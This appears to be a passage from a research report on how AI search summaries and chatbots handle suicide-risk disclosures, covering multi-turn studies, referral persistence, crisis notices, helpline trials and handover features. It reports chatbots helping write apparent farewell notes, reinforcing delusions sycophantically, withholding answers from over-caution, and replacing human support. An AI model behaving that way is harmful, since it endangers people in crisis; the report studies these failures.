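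Newer tests based on whole conversations suggest that models often fail to act on earlier messages, even with access to them. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up gradually, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

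In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the person's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). AI Overview made a similar mistake when it answered the question about the email account as a technical one, but these models also had the earlier messages as evidence of distress.

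### Clinicians' limits and the cost of false alarms

Even clinicians' risk ratings predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz write that a person rated low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, while a person rated high-risk may have recovered and then suffer harm from the mental health system.

Better use of health records can help predict suicide risk. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital studied 89,957 patients whose suicide risk clinicians had rated as minimal, low, moderate or high. They checked hospital records for emergency visits after suicide attempts over the following 90 and 180 days. Machine learning models improved the clinicians' predictions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*. The study used electronic health records, which neither AI Overview nor an ordinary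 chat app has by default.

Common Sense Media tested whether Google's features responded to what a person had just disclosed, and the features failed. Responding to a disclosure is easier than predicting an attempt months ahead, in the same way that a receptionist can call for help when a visitor reports chest pain without being able to predict heart attacks.

A false alarm can also do more harm when it comes from a doctor than from a search engine. A doctor who believes that a patient is at high risk has a duty to intervene and can have the patient held against their will. Mehrotra told Fortune (2025) that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by recommending a hotline. If a search engine shows a phone number to someone who doesn't need it, the number just takes up some space on the screen. That is a reason for a search engine to show help at a lower level of suspicion than a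 doctor would need before acting.

Common Sense Media cites clinical research for its view that an unneeded helpline number hurts nobody. The two papers, from 2014 and 2018, review whether asking people about suicide harms them, so they support that view only indirectly, though a helpline notice is plausibly harmless too.

Klein (2026) reports Google's position in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*: assuming a crisis from an ambiguous query could itself be harmful. That is more plausible when the product refuses to answer than when it adds a helpline number to a useful answer. Mehrotra warned against chatbots that decline any question containing the word "suicide". Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear police involvement or an involuntary hospital stay. A reply that offers only a helpline may therefore leave them without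 help.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when crises are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million personal searches come from people in crisis, and that a system detects 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 950 searches from people in crisis and 49,950 from others. That might be acceptable if the system only added a discreet helpline notice. But if it withheld its answer, nearly 50,000 searches by people who weren't in crisis would go unanswered.

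Common Sense Media argues for vigilance by estimating that about 38,000 of Google's US users die by suicide each year, so a system that caught 95% of crisis signals would still miss about 1,900 of them. Given its estimate, 1,900 is an upper-end figure because the calculation assumes that all 38,000 made a relevant search, but a much smaller number would still matter.

The 95% threshold covers only missed crises, so a search engine could score 100% by putting a helpline on every page. A fuller test would also report how often each feature gave an unneeded referral. Common Sense Media may already have the data. Its notes indicate that the 652 mental health prompts include both features. If so, about 224 of them didn't warrant a referral, and the share that got one anyway would be a first estimate of the false alarm rate.

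## De-escalation: what further turns make possible and what they put at risk

Suppose the person who feels like a burden to their family writes to a chat app, and the model's first reply is good. The model takes the feeling seriously, asks whether they have thought about suicide, and suggests calling a helpline or talking to their sister. The person answers that they do think about it sometimes, but they don't want to bother anyone. Their belief that they are a burden is now also their reason for refusing help. The chat model has to respond to this, whereas a search summary would have ended before the person could answer.

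### What each turn is for

A trained listener starts by acknowledging the distress and asking directly about safety. If the person turns down a suggestion, the listener accepts the answer but tries to find out what stands in the way. The listener returns to the subject later, even if the conversation has moved on.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) reviews clinical research suggesting that asking someone directly about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts and doesn't plant the idea, as some people fear it could. It also cites an analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided it.

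A model limited to a single reply can acknowledge distress, recommend help and ask about safety, but it can't use the answer. It can also guess at common obstacles, for example by mentioning a text line for people who dislike phone calls. It can't find out that a particular user is afraid of bothering someone, or raise the subject again an hour later.

These later steps matter because many people don't take up a referral. Only a minority of people searching about suicide call a crisis line when search engines show them its details, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). Willingness to seek help also tends to fall as symptoms get worse, a pattern psychologists call help negation.

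### Seventeen chatbots and ten refusals

Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a user refuses outside help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. A simulated user opened with one of 15 statements based on the Columbia scale, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever a reply recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times. The refusals stopped at the first reply without such a recommendation. The user then asked to talk about something else and moved on to medieval history.

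The first reply included a referral in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line. A single-turn test that checked only for a referral would therefore have given all 17 chatbots close to full marks. Scoring safety questions as well might have separated the chatbots somewhat, since 73% of first replies included one.

Once the user began refusing help, the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped after a single refusal at least half the time. The severity of the opening statement mattered much less than the choice of chatbot. The average was 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a statement of intent.

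These chatbots almost always included a referral in their first reply, when they had no earlier messages to draw on. The prompts differed from Common Sense Media's, but the lack of a second turn is unlikely to explain why AI Overview missed so many explicit suicidal statements.

### Why persistence is a poor measure of quality

The table shows how five of the chatbots behaved. The three middle columns show what share of replies after a refusal included each step, and the other two columns show shares of conversations.

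| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help | Advised keeping dangerous items out of reach | Recommended help again after the topic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 2% | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 99% | 0% | 83% | 55% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
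| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 29% | 76% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot, but it mostly repeated its recommendation and almost never asked whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least persistent, yet it asked about safety every time, and in three-quarters of conversations it recommended help again after the change of subject. Its persistence score of 0.01 makes it look as if it gave up, but the score is low partly because counting stopped at the first reply without a referral. A counselor who spent one turn asking what made calling so hard, without repeating the phone number, would get the same score.

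Few of the chatbots asked about barriers, as that counselor would. Of 8,818 replies that urged the person to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) did so. The most persistent chatbots contributed a large share of those replies, but even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, asked after only about one refusal in eight.

A simple model shows why the content of the later turns matters more than their number. Suppose that each time a chatbot recommends help, a fraction $p$ of the people still in the conversation accept and a fraction $d$ leave. After $n$ recommendations, the share who have accepted is:

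$$A(n) = \frac{p}{p+d}\left(1-(1-p-d)^n\right)$$

As a hypothetical example, if 3% of the remaining users accepted help and 10% left after each recommendation, 17% would have accepted and 58% would have left after ten recommendations. If asking about barriers raised acceptance to 10% and lowered departures to 5% per round, 26% would have accepted and 13% would have left after three rounds. The real rates can't be estimated from the experiment because its scripted user could neither accept help nor leave.

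In all five model lines where Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions, the newer version persisted less. Average persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines. In both Claude lines it was already low, so it could not fall much. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the decline. On another measure, though, a newer version did better. Claude Opus 5 returned to the referral after the topic change in 59% of conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so more often.

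Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the person's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 first gave crisis line numbers. When the user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about safety, but it no longer mentioned anyone else who could help. Gatekeepers are trained to connect the person with other help, so by that standard a helper who becomes the main source of support has done only part of the job.

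Nepal and colleagues tested models through the raw API without a system prompt, so the same models may behave differently in consumer apps. Their simulated user also refused in the same words every time, while a real person might explain, hesitate or change their mind.

### A model that withdrew

A chatbot can also fail by closing the conversation. Judd and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees test OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The participants played five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one per message. After each reply, the participant recorded whether the model had acknowledged the risk, shown empathy, recommended help and invited the client to say more.

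The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the person to reach out to someone, but it invited further discussion in only 14% of its 829 replies. These invitations became rarer as disclosures accumulated. If the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance for the same disclosure in a first message. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. Someone already afraid of being a burden could easily take a reply that acknowledges the risk but doesn't invite them to say more as confirmation of that fear.

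Each message added both a turn and a risk factor, so the experiment can't show whether the conversation's length or the accumulated risk caused the withdrawal. The experiment also covered only one model, from early 2025. All but the three most persistent chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal. Newer models seem more likely to keep talking and to stop recommending help.

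It isn't settled whether a chatbot should always keep talking to someone in crisis. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compares six models, of which only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further dialogue. It notes that continuing could help a person feel supported until they reach a human responder, but that stopping, with a firm recommendation to contact someone, might be more responsible for a system that can do little to keep anyone safe. Stopping is hard to defend when the person has just refused to contact anyone, since it could leave them with no support.

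### Helping with the task and missing the distress

Further turns also give a person more chances to make requests. The person in the example might later ask for help with a letter thanking their family for everything. On its own, that is a kind letter, but after what they have disclosed, it could be a farewell note.

Transluce examined requests like this as part of a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support made the simulated users more realistic.

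The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people to human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems, including help with farewell notes, arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models also helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user. Axios reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same reply. For example, a model might urge someone to seek support and then write the note anyway, and that reply would pass a test that only counted referrals.

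Transluce's finding about human support is compatible with the declining persistence that Nepal and colleagues found. Transluce compared models across two years, while Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions and looked only at what happened after a refusal. Models could have become much better at offering help since 2024 and then, in the latest releases, quicker to stop offering it.

### Safeguards in long conversations

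In August 2025, after several widely reported cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crisis, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

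OpenAI has since reported progress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations.

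OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind those two percentages, so nobody outside the company can tell how many unsafe replies remain. A rate of 95% can't rise by half, so the 2026 test must have been harder than the 2025 one or measured something different. Because both tests used cases chosen or written to be difficult, neither estimates how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

Independent research suggests that newer models still lose some ability over long conversations. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, into therapy transcripts and synthetic ones. Each statement came after 0 to 200 turns of conversation. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal statements, and scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0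 to 1 and falls when a reader misses real cases or raises false alarms.

Every model family did worse as the conversation got longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The content of the conversation also affected the decline, and adversarial material caused the largest drop. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts but much less in adversarial ones. A chat app could repeat its instructions automatically, though detecting a suicidal statement on request is easier than noticing one while helping with something else.

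A separate layer that monitors the conversation may degrade less as the conversation gets longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system whose performance showed no significant decline between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. But 18 turns is short for someone who returns to a chatbot every night. When at least two of the paper's clinical reviewers found risk in a conversation, they agreed on the turn where it first appeared only 61% of the time.

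The person's own messages can also draw a model into false beliefs. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply. All the newer models showed less delusional and sycophantic behavior than the original chatbots, but GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions more often when it received more of the earlier conversation. The replay may exaggerate the problem because a better model might have steered the conversation elsewhere much earlier.

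*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes an audit of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning behavior was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that conversations with nearly the same total of a harmful behavior can develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average over a whole conversation can hide worsening behavior.

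### When the chatbot is the only one who knows

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist hadn't known she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist persona on Rottenberg's laptop. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

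We can't know from one case what she would have done without ChatGPT, but the case shows that a model can recommend help, which is what most tests measure, and still be the only one a person tells.

The people most likely to rely on a chatbot may also have the least support elsewhere. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24. The heaviest users, 9% of those who used AI, had the greatest emotional needs and were becoming the most dependent on it. Many had experienced bullying or violence at home, so hardship may have led to their heavy use.

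OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company now trains its models to encourage relationships with other people. In one sample reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI that they deserve connection with others too, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question could reveal what makes it hard for the user to talk to people, but it also gives them a reason to keep talking to ChatGPT.

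### What people in crisis valued, and when more turns help

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. About a third of the 53 had no professional or friend available at the time, and a third feared being judged. Another 26% didn't want to burden anyone, the same worry that holds back the person in the example.

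The most common use was venting, at 44%. People valued being able to say everything without interruption or judgment, which a search summary can't offer. Some had simpler needs, such as the 11% who wanted facts about symptoms. One of them asked why their heart was racing and when to go to the hospital, and a single good answer might have been enough.

Afterwards, 60% took a step the researchers counted as positive: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that got them through the night until they could call their therapist. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person became frustrated by the repeated referrals and went to sleep.

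These accounts probably give too favorable a picture. Ajmani and colleagues recruited people through a mental health charity's website and newsletter and asked about their most memorable experience, and 79% were satisfied with that experience. Only four described active suicidal thoughts as the reason they turned to AI. The survey couldn't include anyone who had died, and it had no comparison group to show how many would have taken the same steps anyway.

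The experts suggested using the extra turns to prepare people to contact others. A model could ask who in the person's life might be supportive, help them practice what to say, or find a local service. One advocate warned that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seek reassurance compulsively, so that each comforting answer leads to another question. The model might help them more by encouraging them to tolerate the uncertainty.

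More turns are most useful when the model needs to learn something from the person to choose its next step, and when that step brings the person closer to someone who can help. For example, someone who won't call a helpline for fear of bothering a stranger might accept help writing a two-line message to their sister, and the model could later ask whether they sent it. More turns are least useful when the model repeats itself, and they can do harm when it confirms a delusion or becomes a substitute for other people.

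## Referral: crisis notices, withheld answers and handover

When someone types into a search page that they feel like a burden to their family, the page can show a crisis notice, which is a fixed box of helpline details not written by a model. It can also withhold the AI answer and leave the ordinary links, or hand the person over to a conversation with an AI model or to a human being. The search page itself can't help them write a message to their sister or ask later whether they sent it.

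Crisis notices, withheld answers and handover don't guarantee that the person gets help, and even referrals from trained humans often fail. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites research by Gould and colleagues on suicidal callers to crisis lines. Of those who received a new referral to a mental health service, only 35% had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later.

### What search logs show about notices

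Search engines began adding crisis notices in 2010. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analyzed ten months of suicide-related searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. At the time, Google showed notices in all four places, while Bing showed them only in the US and the UK. Hong Kong and Taiwan therefore allowed a comparison between an engine with notices and one without.

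The share of users who made another suicide-related search did not differ significantly between Google and Bing, either in Taiwan (76% and 80%) or in Hong Kong (75% and 70%). If notices steered people away from the subject, the share should have been lower among Google's users.

The paper's abstract reports no association between displaying a notice and later suicide searches (P = .42), but in the body, that figure comes from comparing people who clicked a notice with people who didn't. Of those who clicked, 38.6% searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of the others. The published test statistics imply that only about 1.5% of the nearly 50,000 people in the comparison clicked. With so few clickers, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 percentage points lower than the others' to 2 points higher.

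Cheng and Yom-Tov also used a regression to estimate whether notices changed which search results people clicked. The estimate for displaying a notice was 9.3, with a standard error of 34, so it is compatible with almost any effect. It is probably this imprecise because the regression used Bing's data, where the only places with notices were the US and the UK, so the model could barely separate the effect of a notice from the effect of the country.

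The main problem is that search logs don't record phone calls, so more data of the same kind wouldn't solve it. Someone who reads the number and dials it looks the same in the log as someone who ignores it. The logs also don't show whether the searcher was in danger, worried about a friend or writing an essay.

Even a fall in later searches would be hard to interpret. People who had used certain explicit phrases were less likely than others to search for methods in the following week. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that some of them may have found what they wanted or harmed themselves.

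They conclude that notices do no harm and that search engines should keep showing them. The recommendation is reasonable, since showing a notice takes little effort, but the evidence shows only that searches didn't visibly get worse. More encouragingly, *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites US reports that notices raised calls to the hotline by 10% in some cases.

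### Advertisements that work like notices

An advertiser can buy space on a search results page and count what people do after they click. Onie and colleagues ran two ad campaigns of this kind on Google.

| | United States, 2019 | Australia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 16 days | 19 days |
| Times shown | 16,505 | 120,881 |
| Clicks | 664 (4.0%) | 6,227 (5.2%) |
| Desired actions after a click | 101 hotline calls (15%) | 1,419 actions of several kinds (23%) |
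| Random assignment | None | A general page or one tailored to the person's age |

The American calls cost an average of $13.57 each in advertising. The Australian figure includes calls, but also people who opened a list of support services, downloaded a file or stayed on the site for more than two minutes.

The paper's subtitle calls the work a randomized controlled trial, but only the Australian campaign assigned anything at random, and only after people had clicked. The published counts imply that about 25% of visitors to the general page took a desired action, compared with 21% of visitors to the age-tailored pages. This difference is weak evidence because the groups had 2,838 and 3,392 clicks, a bigger imbalance than an even random split would normally produce. Neither campaign had a comparison group that saw no advertisement, so the results can't show whether some of the 101 callers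 would have called anyway.

The results by type of search are more useful for designing a notice. People who searched for help clicked most often (6.3%), followed by those whose searches mentioned distress, such as loneliness or debt, but not suicide (5.1%). People who explicitly searched about wanting to die clicked least often (3.5%). Of those who did click, 31% used the page, compared with 22% of those who clicked after searching about distress, but the 31% comes from only 118 clicks.

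The distress searches accounted for 90% of the times the Australian advertisement appeared. As far as Cheng and Yom-Tov could tell, crisis notices appear only for a predefined list of search terms, which might not include a message about being a burden. Google Ads also matches searches that are close in meaning to the advertiser's keywords, so an advertisement could reach someone who types such a message. The Australian pages were written for people who weren't yet in immediate crisis. Alongside the helplines, they offered calming activities and stories from people who had experienced suicidal thoughts.

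Onie and colleagues argue that notices alone are not enough, because people clicked the advertisements even though a notice was probably on the page. Web users tend to skip anything that looks like a banner, which is known as banner blindness. But the researchers couldn't see when a notice appeared, so they don't know how many people skipped one.

### Asking why someone won't call

A crisis notice can also include a question. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. About half of them, chosen at random, also got a question about how likely they were to use those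 services.

Only 22% answered "very likely". The others saw a menu of reasons for not using the services, and choosing one opened a short message. Someone who feared a police visit, for example, could read that helplines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases. The most common reason, chosen by 53%, was "I just want to chat".

In a survey several hours later, 49% of the people assigned to the extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 40% of the others. Only 41% of participants answered the survey. Counting everyone who didn't answer as a non-user lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional user for every 23 people assigned to the step. The answers were self-reported, and Morris is a co-founder of Koko.

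A later test of the same idea had a less encouraging result. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, has an online self-test for suicidal thoughts that about 3,800 people complete each month. About 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who said they were unlikely to contact the helpline. They asked everyone what held them back. Half then received a message about their reason, with quotations from counselors and a person who had sought help, and half received general advice.

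Among the 772 who finished, 33% of the first group and 36% of the second used a direct link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did slightly raise people's estimates of how likely they were to make contact later.

Both groups used the link far more than the usual 10% or less. Even if everyone who dropped out ignored it, the shares would still be 20% and 24%. People who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help, but the page also differed from the usual one. It asked everyone for a reason and ended with two buttons, one for leaving and one for the helpline.

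The results of the two trials are consistent if the question matters more than the reply to it. On Koko, only the treatment group was asked anything, and it did better, while in the Dutch trial both groups were asked and did about equally well. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that asking people about their intentions may have had an effect of its own. The trials measured different outcomes, though, so a direct test would need a third group that sees the buttons without the question.

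A search engine could add a question with a few buttons to a crisis notice without needing a chatbot, since Bing's clarification pane has the same basic form. The options would need to include a reason that Koko left out, which is that the person doesn't believe they're really in danger. Some Koko users avoided the services for this reason, but the researchers didn't want to tell them they were wrong without knowing. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason, chosen by 27%, was thinking that one's problems weren't serious enough. Someone who doesn't want to bother anyone might well choose it too.

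Little other research is available. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of easy-to-reach services, covers 24 studies, only three of which examined messages to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk.

### When the AI answer is withheld

Common Sense Media accepts that showing no AI answer can be the right choice for a sensitive search. It considers the crisis box that Google already shows in ordinary results safer than anything an AI model writes. But in its tests, the box didn't reliably appear when there was no AI answer. The same disclosure could produce a hotline, a list of links or nothing. AI Mode responded to the message about being a burden with links that included two to forums where users discuss suicidal thoughts.

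Small changes in wording seemed to affect the response. Testers who wrote that they couldn't stop using a substance tended to get the crisis box. But a tester who was trying to quit and described symptoms of acute withdrawal, which can be dangerous, got no response from AI Overview and only links from AI Mode. When testers disclosed that someone had made or shared intimate images of them, AI Overview often returned only links.

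A deliberate fallback, such as a crisis notice, is easier to check than a missing answer. The company decides in advance which searches trigger it, clinicians can review the text, and testers can confirm that it appears. When an answer is missing, the ranking system determines what the person sees, and perhaps nobody has reviewed that page with a crisis in mind. The tests suggest that Google decides whether to withhold an answer separately from whether to show the crisis notice. A simple improvement would be to show the notice whenever the system withholds an answer because the subject is sensitive.

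The quality of the links would still matter. In Cheng and Yom-Tov's data, people whose results contained a larger share of pages discouraging suicide were more likely to search for prevention information in the following week. No other factor they tested, including the notice, predicted those searches. The mix of pages also varied by place. In Taiwan, 13.8% of the pages Bing displayed encouraged suicide, romanticized it or described methods, and 15.0% discouraged it. Those figures are from 2017, but they show how much a links-only response depends on what the search engine ranks highly.

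Common Sense Media recommends a standard crisis box, with the same wording in both AI features, for every search above a defined level of severity. That would make the response predictable once the system recognizes a crisis, but it wouldn't help with the indirect messages that the system misses.

### Helpline numbers that no longer work

AI Overview and AI Mode both sometimes recommended the National Eating Disorders Association helpline, which has been disconnected since 2023. Common Sense Media names a working alternative, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, which is open on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. Eastern time. Someone who searches on a Saturday night needs a different service, so a good notice also has to account for opening hours.

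The testers also found that the features sometimes gave the wrong number for a US organization that supports victims of intimate-image abuse, and that they listed British and Australian organizations for accounts in California.

A phone number that was correct when a web page was published can later go out of date. In 2017 Koko referred American users with eating disorders to the National Eating Disorders Association, which was sound advice then. Many web pages from those years probably still list the association's old number, and a model that composes its answer from web pages can copy it.

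With a fixed notice, the company can correct a phone number once and the change appears everywhere. Common Sense Media wants Google to keep a verified database of crisis services, updated on a set schedule and matched to the user's location. A product could also let the model write a response to the person's situation while the software inserts the number from the database.

Wrong helpline numbers also make tests harder to score. A scorer who counts any named helpline as a referral would give full credit for a line that nobody answers. For a person already reluctant to call, such a line may be worse than no number, because they might not try again.

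### From a search summary to a conversation

Google introduced the handover from AI Overview to AI Mode as a convenience for ordinary searches. It started testing an "Ask Anything" button on phones in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026). Google said in *Just ask anything* that people in its tests preferred a search that flowed naturally into a conversation. The combined experience went live worldwide on phones and computers in May 2026, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

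Moving to AI Mode probably helps someone in crisis, since AI Mode gave referrals more often in Common Sense Media's tests. But the box appears only beneath an AI Overview, so it is missing from some of the searches where the page offers the least help. A person who gets only links has to think of opening AI Mode on their own.

Google could automatically send a search that discloses suicidal thoughts to AI Mode, as it already does when someone attaches a photo or a file. The person would then have a model that can ask questions, but some people might be alarmed to find that a private search had turned into a chat. Google could instead put an invitation to chat next to the crisis notice and let the person choose.

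After a user discloses a crisis, AI Mode doesn't regularly direct them to a person, and they can continue with other topics. Google's separate chatbot, Gemini, does try to hand users over to human support, according to Common Sense Media.

Google redesigned how Gemini refers users to crisis lines in April 2026. When a conversation suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, the app shows a panel that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or visit its website, with one touch. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). The update also announced $30 million over three years for crisis lines around the world, which will need the capacity to answer the people that chatbots send them.

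A visible button partly solves the problem of chatbots that stop recommending help after one refusal, because the referral no longer depends on what the model writes next. But the panel only helps if it appears, and in KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* (2026), Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University, asked who decides when it appears and how. Google didn't answer that in its announcement or say how many people use the panel to contact a crisis line.

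Experts disagree about whether the conversation should continue after a referral. Common Sense Media wants Google Search to make users pause after certain harmful searches before continuing. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation may amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. A pause makes more sense when someone keeps searching for dangerous information than when they have just said how they feel, and a product could treat the two cases differently.

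### Reaching a person

In clinical practice, a "warm handoff" means a provider directly connects someone with the next source of care instead of just giving them a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That research concerned human providers, so it doesn't show that a chatbot could achieve the same effect.

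Gemini's panel shortens the path to a crisis line, but it isn't a warm handoff in this sense because nobody introduces the user to the counselor. A warmer version might let the user approve a short summary for the counselor to read first, so that the user doesn't have to start over. The crisis line would have to agree to receive these summaries, and there would need to be strict limits on what the company could share.

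Saltz and Leibowicz also point out that telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, isn't a safety plan. A safety plan is a document that a person and a clinician write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts and ways to keep dangerous items out of reach. A chat app could help someone start one, while a search page could at most link to a template.

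Helplines are also only one place people look for support. In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults*, 8.9% of adults reported a mental health crisis in the past year. Among those who sought help, 17.5% contacted 988, while 53.2% turned to health care providers and 39.8% to family or friends. A notice that lists only a helpline leaves out the sources that more of these people used.

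In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly with human support. That May, OpenAI introduced a feature that involves a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. An adult user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them and suggests ways to begin.
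3. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message contains no chat details or transcripts.

OpenAI already sent similar alerts to parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. For adults, Trusted Contact comes closer to a warm handoff than a phone number does, because another person learns of the danger and can reach out first. But the contact is not a clinician, and an hour is a long time in an emergency. Fear of an alert could also make some people hide what they are thinking, as fear of an involuntary hospital stay already does.

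Few people may know that the feature exists. When a radio producer set up a new ChatGPT account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the app never mentioned it. When she asked about it directly, ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company said adoption was good but gave no numbers.

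The person who feels like a burden would have to add their sister before the feature could work. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR she wasn't sure a chatbot could help people overcome that kind of barrier to reaching out. People in peer support groups run by another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said the app would ideally offer the feature to every user before any emergency.

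## Short replies: what voice answers and summaries leave out

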